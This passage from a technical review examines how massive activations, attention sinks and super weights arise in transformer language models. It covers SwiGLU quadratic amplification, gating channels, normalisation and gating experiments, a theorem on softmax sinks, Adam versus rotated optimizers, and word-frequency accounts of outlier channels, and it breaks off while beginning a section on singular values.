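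The pattern was similar in the other Llama and Qwen models they examined. In Qwen3 14B, for example, block 14 of 80 injects the values and block 79 cancels them. Qwen2.5 7B needs two blocks to inject them and two to cancel them. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the jump in every model they studied to a single layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. That description doesn't quite fit Qwen2.5 7B, but both analyses find that a feed-forward block causes the jump.

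Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, had described the same jump using whole vectors instead of single channels. In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block raised the average norm of first tokens from 3.49 to 932. They collected every vector with a norm above 500 from 1,000 texts, across all layers. The average angle between two of these vectors was only 3.1 degrees, so a spike token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the token or the text.

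They also derived a condition for the layer that cancels the spike. If $x$ is the spike token's vector and $Rx$ is a linear approximation of what the layer adds, then cancellation requires $x+Rx\approx 0$, or $Rx\approx -x$, so $x$ must be close to an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann found such an eigenvector in layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, which contains block 62.

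Hybrid models can repeat the cycle several times. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that combine Gated DeltaNet layers with varying proportions of full-attention layers. On the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", activations at the first token and the first period spiked just before each full-attention layer. These spikes were isolated when there were few full-attention layers, but merged into a plateau like that of an ordinary transformer as the proportion increased.

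### Why the growth is quadratic

A SwiGLU feed-forward block multiplies two projections of the same input, so a large component of the input can enter the product twice. To see when this produces a spike, consider one hidden unit $i$ of the block. It has gate weights $g_i$ and up weights $u_i$, which are column $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and it feeds output channel $k$ through a single down-projection weight $w_{ki}$. The output in channel $k$ is

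$$F_k(\tilde h)=\sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\tilde h g_i)\,(\tilde h u_i).$$

For large positive inputs SiLU changes almost nothing: $\mathrm{SiLU}(5)$ is 4.97. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in the injecting block of Llama 2 7B, the gate as a whole acts on spike tokens almost as if SiLU were absent. Leaving it out gives

$$F_k(\tilde h)\approx\sum_i w_{ki}(\tilde h g_i)(\tilde h u_i)=\tilde h\,U_k\,\tilde h^{\top},\qquad U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^{\top}.$$

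This is a quadratic form: doubling $\tilde h$ quadruples the output. Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$ does not alter the result, because a number equals its own transpose. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_j$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_{kj}$, so

$$F_k(\tilde h)\approx\sum_j\lambda_{kj}\,(\tilde h s_j)^2.$$

In most channels no eigenvalue stands out. In the spike channels, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one far larger than the rest. Call it $\lambda_k$ and its eigenvector $s_\star$. Since RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a norm of $\sqrt d$, the projection $\tilde h s_\star$ equals $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Therefore

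$$F_k(\tilde h)\approx\lambda_k(\tilde h s_\star)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

(The last step in Sun, Canziani and colleagues reads $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the squares.)

In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096. For a vector pointing in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so $d\cos^2\theta$ averages 1 and the output is about $\lambda_k$. If the vector's cosine with $s_\star$ is 0.5, $d\cos^2\theta$ is 1,024. The block can therefore amplify an aligned token about a thousand times more than a typical one, even though normalisation has given both the same length.

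The learned scaling factors of RMSNorm can add to the difference. The derivation folds these factors into the weight matrices, but they multiply the vector before it enters the feed-forward block. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's largest entries are in the same positions as the largest scaling factors, which makes its normalised vector much longer than those of other tokens. They conclude that the feed-forward block mainly causes the spike and the scaling factors help set its size.

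The spike channels of a model rise together because they have nearly the same $s_\star$. The formula for $U_k$ suggests why. The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ belong to the hidden unit and are the same for every output channel, which contributes only the number $w_{ki}$. If one unit dominates several channels, all of them inherit its direction. The gate and up weights of the dominant units are also nearly parallel, and this matters because the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $g_iu_i^{\top}$ are

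$$\tfrac12\left(g_i^{\top}u_i\pm\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert\right).$$

Parallel vectors give one large eigenvalue and one equal to zero, whereas perpendicular vectors would give two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, with no single preferred direction.

A shared direction also fixes the ratio between spike channels, because $F_k/F_l\approx\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ for every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues report 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 as the four largest values for a text in LLaMA2-7B. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to the other, the ratio between the two channels is nearly the same for both tokens (1.69 and 1.68).

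The same formula explains how one weight can matter so much. If a single hidden unit $i$ dominates, then $\lambda_k\approx w_{ki}\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert u_i\rVert$, so setting $w_{ki}$ to zero removes the amplification in channel $k$. In Llama 2 7B, Yu and colleagues located the super weight in the second layer, between hidden unit 7890 and channel 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in two channels, including channel 2533, and block 4 injects them in that same layer.

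### Which tokens set off the amplifier

Almost any token becomes a spike token in first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in that position in seven models, and between 98.40% (Qwen2.5) and 99.93% (Qwen3) of them spiked. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 spiked. The same items rarely spiked in later positions. Most of the items that did not spike in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings were still close to their initial values.

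The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block multiplies its normalised vector by the sum of all the heads' OV matrices. This sum is the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed map turns the first token's vector toward $s_\star$. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann measured the coefficient of token vectors in LLaMA2-7B along the direction that triggers their version of the amplifier. The coefficient was around 1.5 for a token in first position and much smaller for the same token in second position.

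But a fixed linear map cannot be the whole explanation. It sends a vector and its negative to opposite outputs, so it cannot turn every embedding toward one direction. Either trained embeddings share a component, or the first layer's nonlinear feed-forward block helps align them. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann fed LLaMA2-7B random vectors in place of embeddings. In first position, even these vectors reached higher norms than ordinary later tokens, though sometimes lower norms than real words did. Some of the effect therefore does not depend on the embeddings being trained.

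Periods and newlines are harder to explain. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and so undergo nearly the same transformation as a first token. But Wang, Zhang and Salzmann removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and passed each vocabulary item individually through the remaining blocks. Four of the five largest norms belonged to the period, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the BOS marker. So in this model, a period can become a spike token without attention. Attention must still have some influence, because only the first period in a text spikes, and an earlier period can affect a later one only through attention.

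### One channel or one direction?

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this account's claims that the gate acts as if SiLU were absent and that the input's overall direction sets off the spike. They compared the gate's values before and after SiLU for first tokens in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of norms would both be 1.

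| Model | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio | Gating channel (sign) | Dominant hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 (+) | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 (+) | 2427, 198 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 (+) | 1417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 (−) | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 (−) | 11696, 1368 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 (−) | 5601, 3295, 3750 |

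Mao and colleagues judge the assumption approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B, the model Sun, Canziani and colleagues used for their main analysis. They propose instead that one channel of the block's normalised input, the gating channel, controls the spike. They identify it as the channel where the average first token differs most from the average second token.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is channel 894. In a sequence of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.807 in that channel and magnitudes below 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values of 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029 in channel 894. Only the first token had massive activations after the block, which in this model reach about 400.

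To see how 8.8 can become 400, write the input as a value $x$ in channel $c$ plus fixed values in all other channels. The gate input of hidden unit $i$ is then $x\,g_{ci}$ plus a constant, and its up projection is $x\,u_{ci}$ plus another constant. As $x$ grows, the constants matter less and less. SiLU passes the gate input almost unchanged if $g_{ci}$ is positive and reduces it to nearly zero if $g_{ci}$ is negative. The output in channel $k$ therefore approaches

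$$F_k\approx x^2\sum_{i:\,g_{ci}>0}w_{ki}\,g_{ci}\,u_{ci}.$$

If $x$ becomes very negative instead, the sum runs over the units with negative $g_{ci}$. This is why the gating channel has a sign, and why three of the six models respond to a large negative value.

Mao and colleagues measured how much each hidden unit contributes to this sum, taking into account the size of all its output weights. For channel 894, unit 1417 accounted for 99.98% of the total squared contribution. The block's output is therefore nearly a multiple of column 1417 of the down-projection, which contains that unit's output weights. The largest of these weights lead to the spike channels. With $x=8.807$, $x^2$ is 77.6. If channel 894 alone produced the largest spike, the product $w\,g\,u$ for that spike channel would have to be about 5.2. The next-highest value among the five tokens, 1.029, would then produce an output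 of only about 5.5, so an input 8.6 times as large gives an output about 73 times as large, though the formula is less accurate for small $x$.

The disagreement about SiLU is smaller than it looks, because the test covers all 8,192 hidden units of the block, while almost the entire spike in LLaMA-3.2-1B comes from one. That unit's gate input is large and positive, so SiLU changes it very little, although it shuts off many other units. The quadratic form needs a correction, because units with closed gates must drop out of the sum, but the spike still grows with the square of the input. The formulas coincide if $s_\star$ lies along a single channel, since $\tilde h s_\star$ is then $x$. In LLaMA-2-7B, the dominant units include unit 7890, which has the super weight.

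One channel may be enough to control the spike, but this is less certain. Mao and colleagues found supporting evidence when they fed the LLaMA-3.2-1B block random numbers from a distribution with occasional large values. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1742. The spike grew with the size of the number. This shows that a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce the spike even when the rest of the input is meaningless.

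In real sentences, however, giving the first token an ordinary value in channel 894 does not remove its attention sink. Only this channel of the first token was overwritten, and the average attention the token received was measured in the next layer. At the usual value of 8.81, the token received 0.89 of the attention. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. The other tokens in the earlier example, which did not spike, had values between −0.8 and 1.0, within the range where the share stayed near 0.89.

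The sink may survive with much smaller activations, because RMSNorm needs only a few channels to be large relative to the rest. The first token's other channels may instead push unit 1417 in the same direction, enough to keep its gate open until channel 894 is strongly negative. The trigger would then be a direction spread over several channels, with channel 894 the largest part, which is consistent with the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Recording the output of unit 1417 with channel 894 set to zero would help distinguish these explanations. Neither explains why training produced a particular channel or direction.

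### Finding a super weight

This mechanism suggests a way to find super weights without testing billions of weights. Yu and colleagues run one prompt and look for a layer where both an input and an output of the down-projection are extremely large. The input's index gives the hidden unit $i$ and the output's index gives the channel $k$, which together identify the candidate weight $w_{ki}$. They set this weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk. In Llama-7B, they found the weight from hidden unit 7003 to channel 3968 in the third layer. Removing it reduced the massive activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the rest.

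Restoring that activation only partly repairs a model that has lost its super weight, so the weight must also act in other ways. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put the activation back where it first appears, average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, a recovery of about 10% when measured by average loss per token. The weight also contributes to the same channel for all other tokens, and restoring one activation does not replace those contributions. Removing the weight also made the model give more probability to common tokens: about twice as much to "the", five times as much to the period and ten times as much to the comma.

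### How general are super weights?

In five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and they confirmed the collapse in all five. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its WikiText-2 perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, and removing six from Phi-3-mini raised it from 9.48 to 3,543. Perplexity diverged to infinity after they removed one weight from Mistral-7B and three from Llama-3-8B. OLMo-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell less sharply, from 73.3% to 60.5%, since a model can sometimes rank given answers even when it can no longer predict text.

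They also checked whether the weights behind the largest spikes depend on the prompt. Across 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes every time, while the next most frequent position did so in 63.3% of passages. The nine are therefore a stable property of the model. But the test only identifies which weights produce spikes, so it does not establish that all nine are as critical as the two whose removal ruined the model.

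Despite their importance, these weights were poor candidates for fine-tuning on their own. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights on ARC-Easy and froze everything else. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, which is chance, and OLMo-7B did no better. Training the selected weights' immediate neighbours as well did not help. The small number of trainable weights was not the problem, because training 4,096 random positions in the same down-projections of OLMo-1B raised accuracy to 64.18%, though that control used only one random seed.

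It is less clear that super weights caused the failure. Subramanian and colleagues describe the trained weights in one place as the largest in the model and in another as those at the published coordinates. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 weights in the smallest set must have come from another ranking. Training only the selected weights ruins the model, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the two known super weights from that of the others.

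The same selection problem limits their null result in five other models, where they zeroed only the two largest weights, so they could have missed a super weight. Two of the five, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed the models' massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weights from hidden unit 1417 to the spike channels are obvious candidates for a new test. Gemma-2-9B may be a real exception, since its base version lost little performance without its massive activations.

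Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward subnetworks, provide a better test of generality. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few experts from such models sharply lowers output quality. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, searched for individual super weights by looking for activation spikes rather than large weights. All four models tested had candidates, but zeroing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Its three super weights were in the same experts that the earlier work had found to be critical.

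Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with a single demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. A super weight suggested by one forward pass can therefore be confirmed only by removing it. Large spikes remained even in the three models that survived. This method examines only the down-projection, so it may have missed their source.

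## Are these anomalies needed, or are they by-products of training?

Zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B destroys the model, yet models trained with a slightly different normalisation never develop them and predict text just as well. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Let $a$ be the anomaly, $\theta$ all the other weights, and $\theta^*$ the values those weights reach in ordinary training. Deleting the anomaly from the finished model gives the loss $\mathcal L(\theta^*, a=0)$. Whether a model needs the anomaly depends on the lowest loss that training could reach without it, and

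$$\min_\theta \mathcal L(\theta, a=0)\;\le\;\mathcal L(\theta^*, a=0).$$

The damage from deleting an anomaly is only an upper limit on how much worse the model would perform if it had been trained without the anomaly. The damage can be far greater than that, because the other weights adapted to the anomaly during training. For example, removing BERT's outlier channels ruins the model if done after fine-tuning but does little harm if done before.

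If a model trained without the anomaly does equally well, the anomaly is dispensable, at least at that scale and on that measure. A worse result doesn't prove that the anomaly is needed, because training may have missed a good solution, and only a proof can show that there isn't one. By these standards, massive activations are by-products of common design choices. The case that attention sinks are needed is stronger, but only for models whose heads have no other way to output nothing.

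### Training without massive activations

In their 2026 experiments, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. Changing the normalisation gave the clearest results.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
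| Sandwich with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Pre-norm puts no limit on what a block can add to the residual stream. Sandwich normalisation applies a second RMSNorm to the block's output:

$$H_{i+1}=H_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))\big).$$

An RMSNorm output has length $\sqrt d$, so with 4,096 channels no block can add more than 64 to any one channel, unless the learned scaling factors enlarge it. Under that limit, a value of 520 would take at least nine blocks to build up, whereas in Llama 2 7B a single feed-forward block adds far larger spikes.

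The QK-norm variant keeps the normalisation of block outputs, but in attention it normalises only the queries and keys instead of the whole input. Sun and colleagues take the further drop to 92 as confirmation that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But without input normalisation, a massive activation would also reach the value matrix at full size, which is a separate reason why training would suppress it.

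DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function applied to each channel separately. A huge value in one channel can no longer shrink the others, so it can't produce the near-constant vector that many sinks rely on. Even so, the model formed more sinks, through some other mechanism.

Massive activations don't depend on the SwiGLU feed-forward block. The largest activation was 3,369 with the older GELU design, 688 with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and 637 with extra attention blocks instead. These simpler blocks build up large values gradually, over many layers.

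Other changes moved the sink ratio and the largest activation in opposite directions. Training without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%.

The size of each head had the strongest effect on sinks. With 32 heads, increasing the head dimension from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%, and perplexity improved from 11.3 to 10.1. Most of the increase in sinks remained when the total number of attention parameters stayed constant, so the extra parameters explain little of it.

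A high sink ratio is not a reliable sign of a well-trained model, although Sun and colleagues suggest that the ratio indicates how well optimization has gone. Keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up, instead of letting it decay, raised the sink ratio to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7. Another result does fit their suggestion: a learning rate that was too low gave both a poor perplexity (11.8) and a low sink ratio (18.6%).

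### Giving each head an off switch

A head with a learned gate can switch itself off without using a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 ways of adding such a gate. The most successful works as follows:

1. The head computes its attention weights and its mixture of values in the usual way. Call the result for token $i$ $z_i$.
2. A new matrix $W_\theta$ turns the same token's normalised vector $\tilde h_i$ into one number for each channel of $z_i$, and a sigmoid squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.
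3. The head multiplies its result by these numbers, $z_i' = z_i\odot\sigma(\tilde h_i W_\theta)$.
4. The output projection $W_O$ carries $z_i'$ back to the residual stream.

Suppose no word matches a head's query and its attention spreads over the text, so that its output is an unwanted average of 1.21. A gate of 0.05 reduces this to 0.06, so the head does not have to send its attention anywhere in particular.

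The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. Each model has 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per channel of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
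| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The weaker gates, which all leave much of the attention sink in place, show what a head needs in order to work without one. A gate shared across heads can't turn one head off while leaving another on. A gate on the values depends on the token being attended to, so it can't turn a head off for one query token and leave it on for the next. A gate that ignores the input can't respond to the text, and a gate with a minimum of 0.5 can at most halve the output. Sinks can also persist when activations are small, as they do with the gate on the values and under sandwich normalisation.

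Removing sinks does not account for most of the improvement in perplexity. The shared gate achieved 85% of the best gate's gain while 30.1% of attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate places between the value matrix and the output projection, which otherwise act as a single linear map. Extra parameters do not explain the gain, because adding 16 query heads used as many parameters as the best gate and lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

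They also trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward blocks to offset the parameters added by the gates. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with gates and 6.180 without. The gated models had no attention sink and could be trained at higher learning rates. In one comparison of 48-layer models at a learning rate of 0.008, the model without gates diverged, while the gated model trained successfully.

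Gates made little difference on long texts within the range the models had trained on. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on the RULER benchmark and the ungated one 79.5. After the position encoding was rescaled to extend both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest, without proof, that sinks adapt poorly to the rescaling.

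Sun and colleagues replicated the main finding in their 7-billion-parameter models. A gate for each head cut the sink ratio to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. A single gate per token, shared by all heads, left the ratio at 31.2%. Gates that depended only on a token's position left it at 41.1%.

A simpler change had already removed most sinks in small models. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, added 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

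$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. If every score is very negative, all the weights approach zero. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, this "softmax-1" lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46% to 4% without harming perplexity.

### When a softmax model must have a sink

These experiments show that language models can do without sinks if their attention can output nothing. Ran-Milo's 2026 theorem addresses models whose attention can't, and it applies under specific conditions:

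- **Input.** A text has at least four tokens, each with at least five coordinates. Three coordinates mark whether the token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, except that BOS has no content. The trigger can be at any position after BOS.
- **Task.** At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero.
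- **Model.** It is a single softmax attention layer with one head, no feed-forward block and no residual connection.
- **Error.** The loss is the largest error at any position on any possible input, so a low average error is not enough.

For a given text length, token size and content distribution, and any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta>0$ such that any model with loss at most $\eta$ will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, put at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. For a stack of such layers, with the trigger in third position or later, this is guaranteed only at one layer and one position.

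The theorem fails without its single-head condition. Suppose the layer has two heads with opposite OV matrices that both map BOS to zero. At ordinary positions, both heads spread their attention evenly over the tokens after BOS, and their outputs cancel. At the trigger, one head switches its attention to BOS, so only the other head's average remains. This layer solves the task to any desired accuracy without a sink at any non-trigger position. Real models have many heads per layer, so the theorem does not prove that they must have sinks.

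Training may still favour sinks where other solutions exist. When Ran-Milo trained small models with several heads and residual connections on the task, softmax models formed sinks in many but not all heads. Models with ReLU attention, where the attention weights don't have to add up to one, formed no sinks.

The theorem is consistent with the results for gates. Its argument extends to any form of attention whose weights always sum to at least a fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never raises the weight on an existing one. A gate can multiply all of a head's weights by nearly zero, and softmax-1 can make them all small, so the theorem does not apply to either. The sandwich-normalised and DynamicTanh models, which kept the ordinary softmax, still had sinks.

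Sun and colleagues trained some models only on long contexts. These models also kept the ordinary softmax, yet they had few sinks on the first token. Unless the sinks moved to other tokens, these models needed silent heads less, and the theorem's task doesn't represent well what they do.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) trained the same softmax model with two different objectives. The model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when the loss covered every token, but only 4.9% when the loss covered just the answer to a final question. This fits the idea that sinks form when heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read. The study adds little about long contexts, because its models have about one million parameters, its longest test used 768 tokens, and its million-token measurements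 are only planned.

Accuracy was similar in both cases, at 32.0% and 33.3%, but a model could score 25% by picking one of the four candidate values in the text at random. The test therefore can't show whether sinks help with harder retrieval. The share of attention on the first token also varied widely across three runs of the model with the full loss (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%). If larger models vary even a fraction as much, the gap between 46.0% and 44.7% in the normalisation experiments could be due to variation between runs.

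The same study found no clear effect of gated attention on sinks, but its gates never learned to close, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. The study also describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a million-token window and gates in its full-attention layers. Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so it is unknown whether gates still prevent sinks at that length.

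### Why particular channels?

Normalisation explains how large values persist, but not why they line up with individual channels. The layout of the residual stream gives no channel a special role, so something in training must single them out. The leading suspect is Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers. It updates each weight $\theta_c$ by

$$\theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c-\eta\,\frac{m_c}{\sqrt{v_c}+\varepsilon},$$

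where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_c$ and $v_c$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant.

Suppose the first gradient for two weights is $(4,3)$. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along $(4,3)$, regardless of the axes used. Adam divides each coordinate by its own size, so it moves them along $(1,1)$. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes $(5,0)$, Adam moves along $(1,0)$, which is $(0.8,0.6)$ in the original axes. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, so it can treat individual channels differently from other directions.

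In 2024, Kaul and colleagues tested this with OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step there and rotates the step back. They measured outliers by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is about 3 for a normal distribution and much higher if a few channels dominate. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, the results were:

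| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers on ordinary tokens but barely affected those on the first token unless the softmax was also changed. The outlier channels that affect most tokens therefore seem to have partly different causes from the massive activations of a few tokens.

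Shorter runs gave similar results. With softmax-1 and one learned scale per normalisation layer, kurtosis was 140.0 under Adam and 3.0 under OrthoAdam. Plain gradient descent with momentum gave 5.0, though it needed eight times as much training. When Kaul and colleagues restored RMSNorm's separate scale for each channel, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 380.9. This fits the optimizer account, because separate scales also treat channels as special. Restoring the ordinary softmax instead raised kurtosis to 323.0. The optimizer account does not explain this, because the softmax uses only attention scores, which don't depend on the choice of axes.

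He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reached a similar conclusion with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam along axes learned from the gradients instead of random ones. In a 125-million-parameter model with pre-norm, switching from AdamW (Adam with weight decay) to SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and lowered perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. (They compute kurtosis from each channel's root-mean-square size, so the figures aren't comparable with those for OrthoAdam.)

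They also designed a block without the usual normalisation layers, and it had few outliers even with AdamW. In 7-billion-parameter models, kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm but stayed below 10 with this block, at a similar loss. They therefore attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm and an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately.

An identity from the same paper helps explain how the two interact. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens in $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

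$$n^2d\cdot\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

The right-hand side grows as the tokens' vectors become more alike. Rotating the channels doesn't change that side, but it does change how the left-hand side divides between kurtosis and correlations among channels. If all tokens have the same vector, kurtosis is $d$ when that vector lies along one channel and 1 when it is spread evenly over all of them. Similar vectors thus share a strong direction, and the optimizer can influence whether that direction lines up with a channel. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis, which peaked at over 1,000, also had the most similar token vectors.

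In a later, larger-scale test on 7-billion-parameter models, Sun and colleagues kept Adam but varied its settings. The parameter $\beta_2$ sets how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,855 but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. Adam's settings therefore affect the size of the spikes, but this test can't establish that Adam causes them.

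### The rival explanation from word frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, trace outlier channels to the uneven token frequencies of the training text, in which a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare. In BERT, the size of a token's values in two outlier channels correlated with its frequency in the training data, most strongly in early layers for one channel and in middle layers for the other. With both channels disabled, the model predicted common tokens too often and rare ones not often enough.

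They then trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training text | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator token only once per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

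The third model supports the frequency account, since removing any one channel did little harm once the word frequencies were flattened. But the replacements also turned many sentences into nonsense, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The second model is harder to reconcile with the account. Separators were about ten times rarer in its training text, yet it depended far more on its outlier channel. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this was because it had only one.

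Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed too. Models of protein sequences and audio, with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, had no outlier channels that met the criteria. An image model had two, even though image patches have no word frequencies. Disabling both cut its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Frequency also poorly explains massive activations at the first token, because almost any token triggers them there. It may matter more for periods and newlines, which are common and prone to spikes. Frequency is also compatible with the optimizer explanation, because common tokens could supply a strong shared direction that Adam then aligns with a channel. Training models on text with natural and flattened word frequencies, using Adam and a rotated optimizer on each, could separate the two effects. If frequency supplies the direction and Adam aligns it, outlier channels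 should be prominent only with natural text and ordinary Adam.

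## How much of an attention weight matrix is learned structure?

Training starts from random weights. If much of a finished weight matrix were still random, that would help explain why models work after so many deletions, and engineers might be able to discard the random part safely. Several groups have tried to separate learned structure from randomness by comparing a matrix's singular values with those of a random matrix of the same size. The results depend heavily on how one estimates the noise, and removing a part that looks random may harm the model.

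### Singular values

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions that it treats independently:

$$W=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the $v_k$. The matrix turns an input's component along $u_k$ to point along $v_k$ and multiplies its length by the singular value $s_k$. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which researchers often call its energy.

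These two matrices have the same four entries in different places:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

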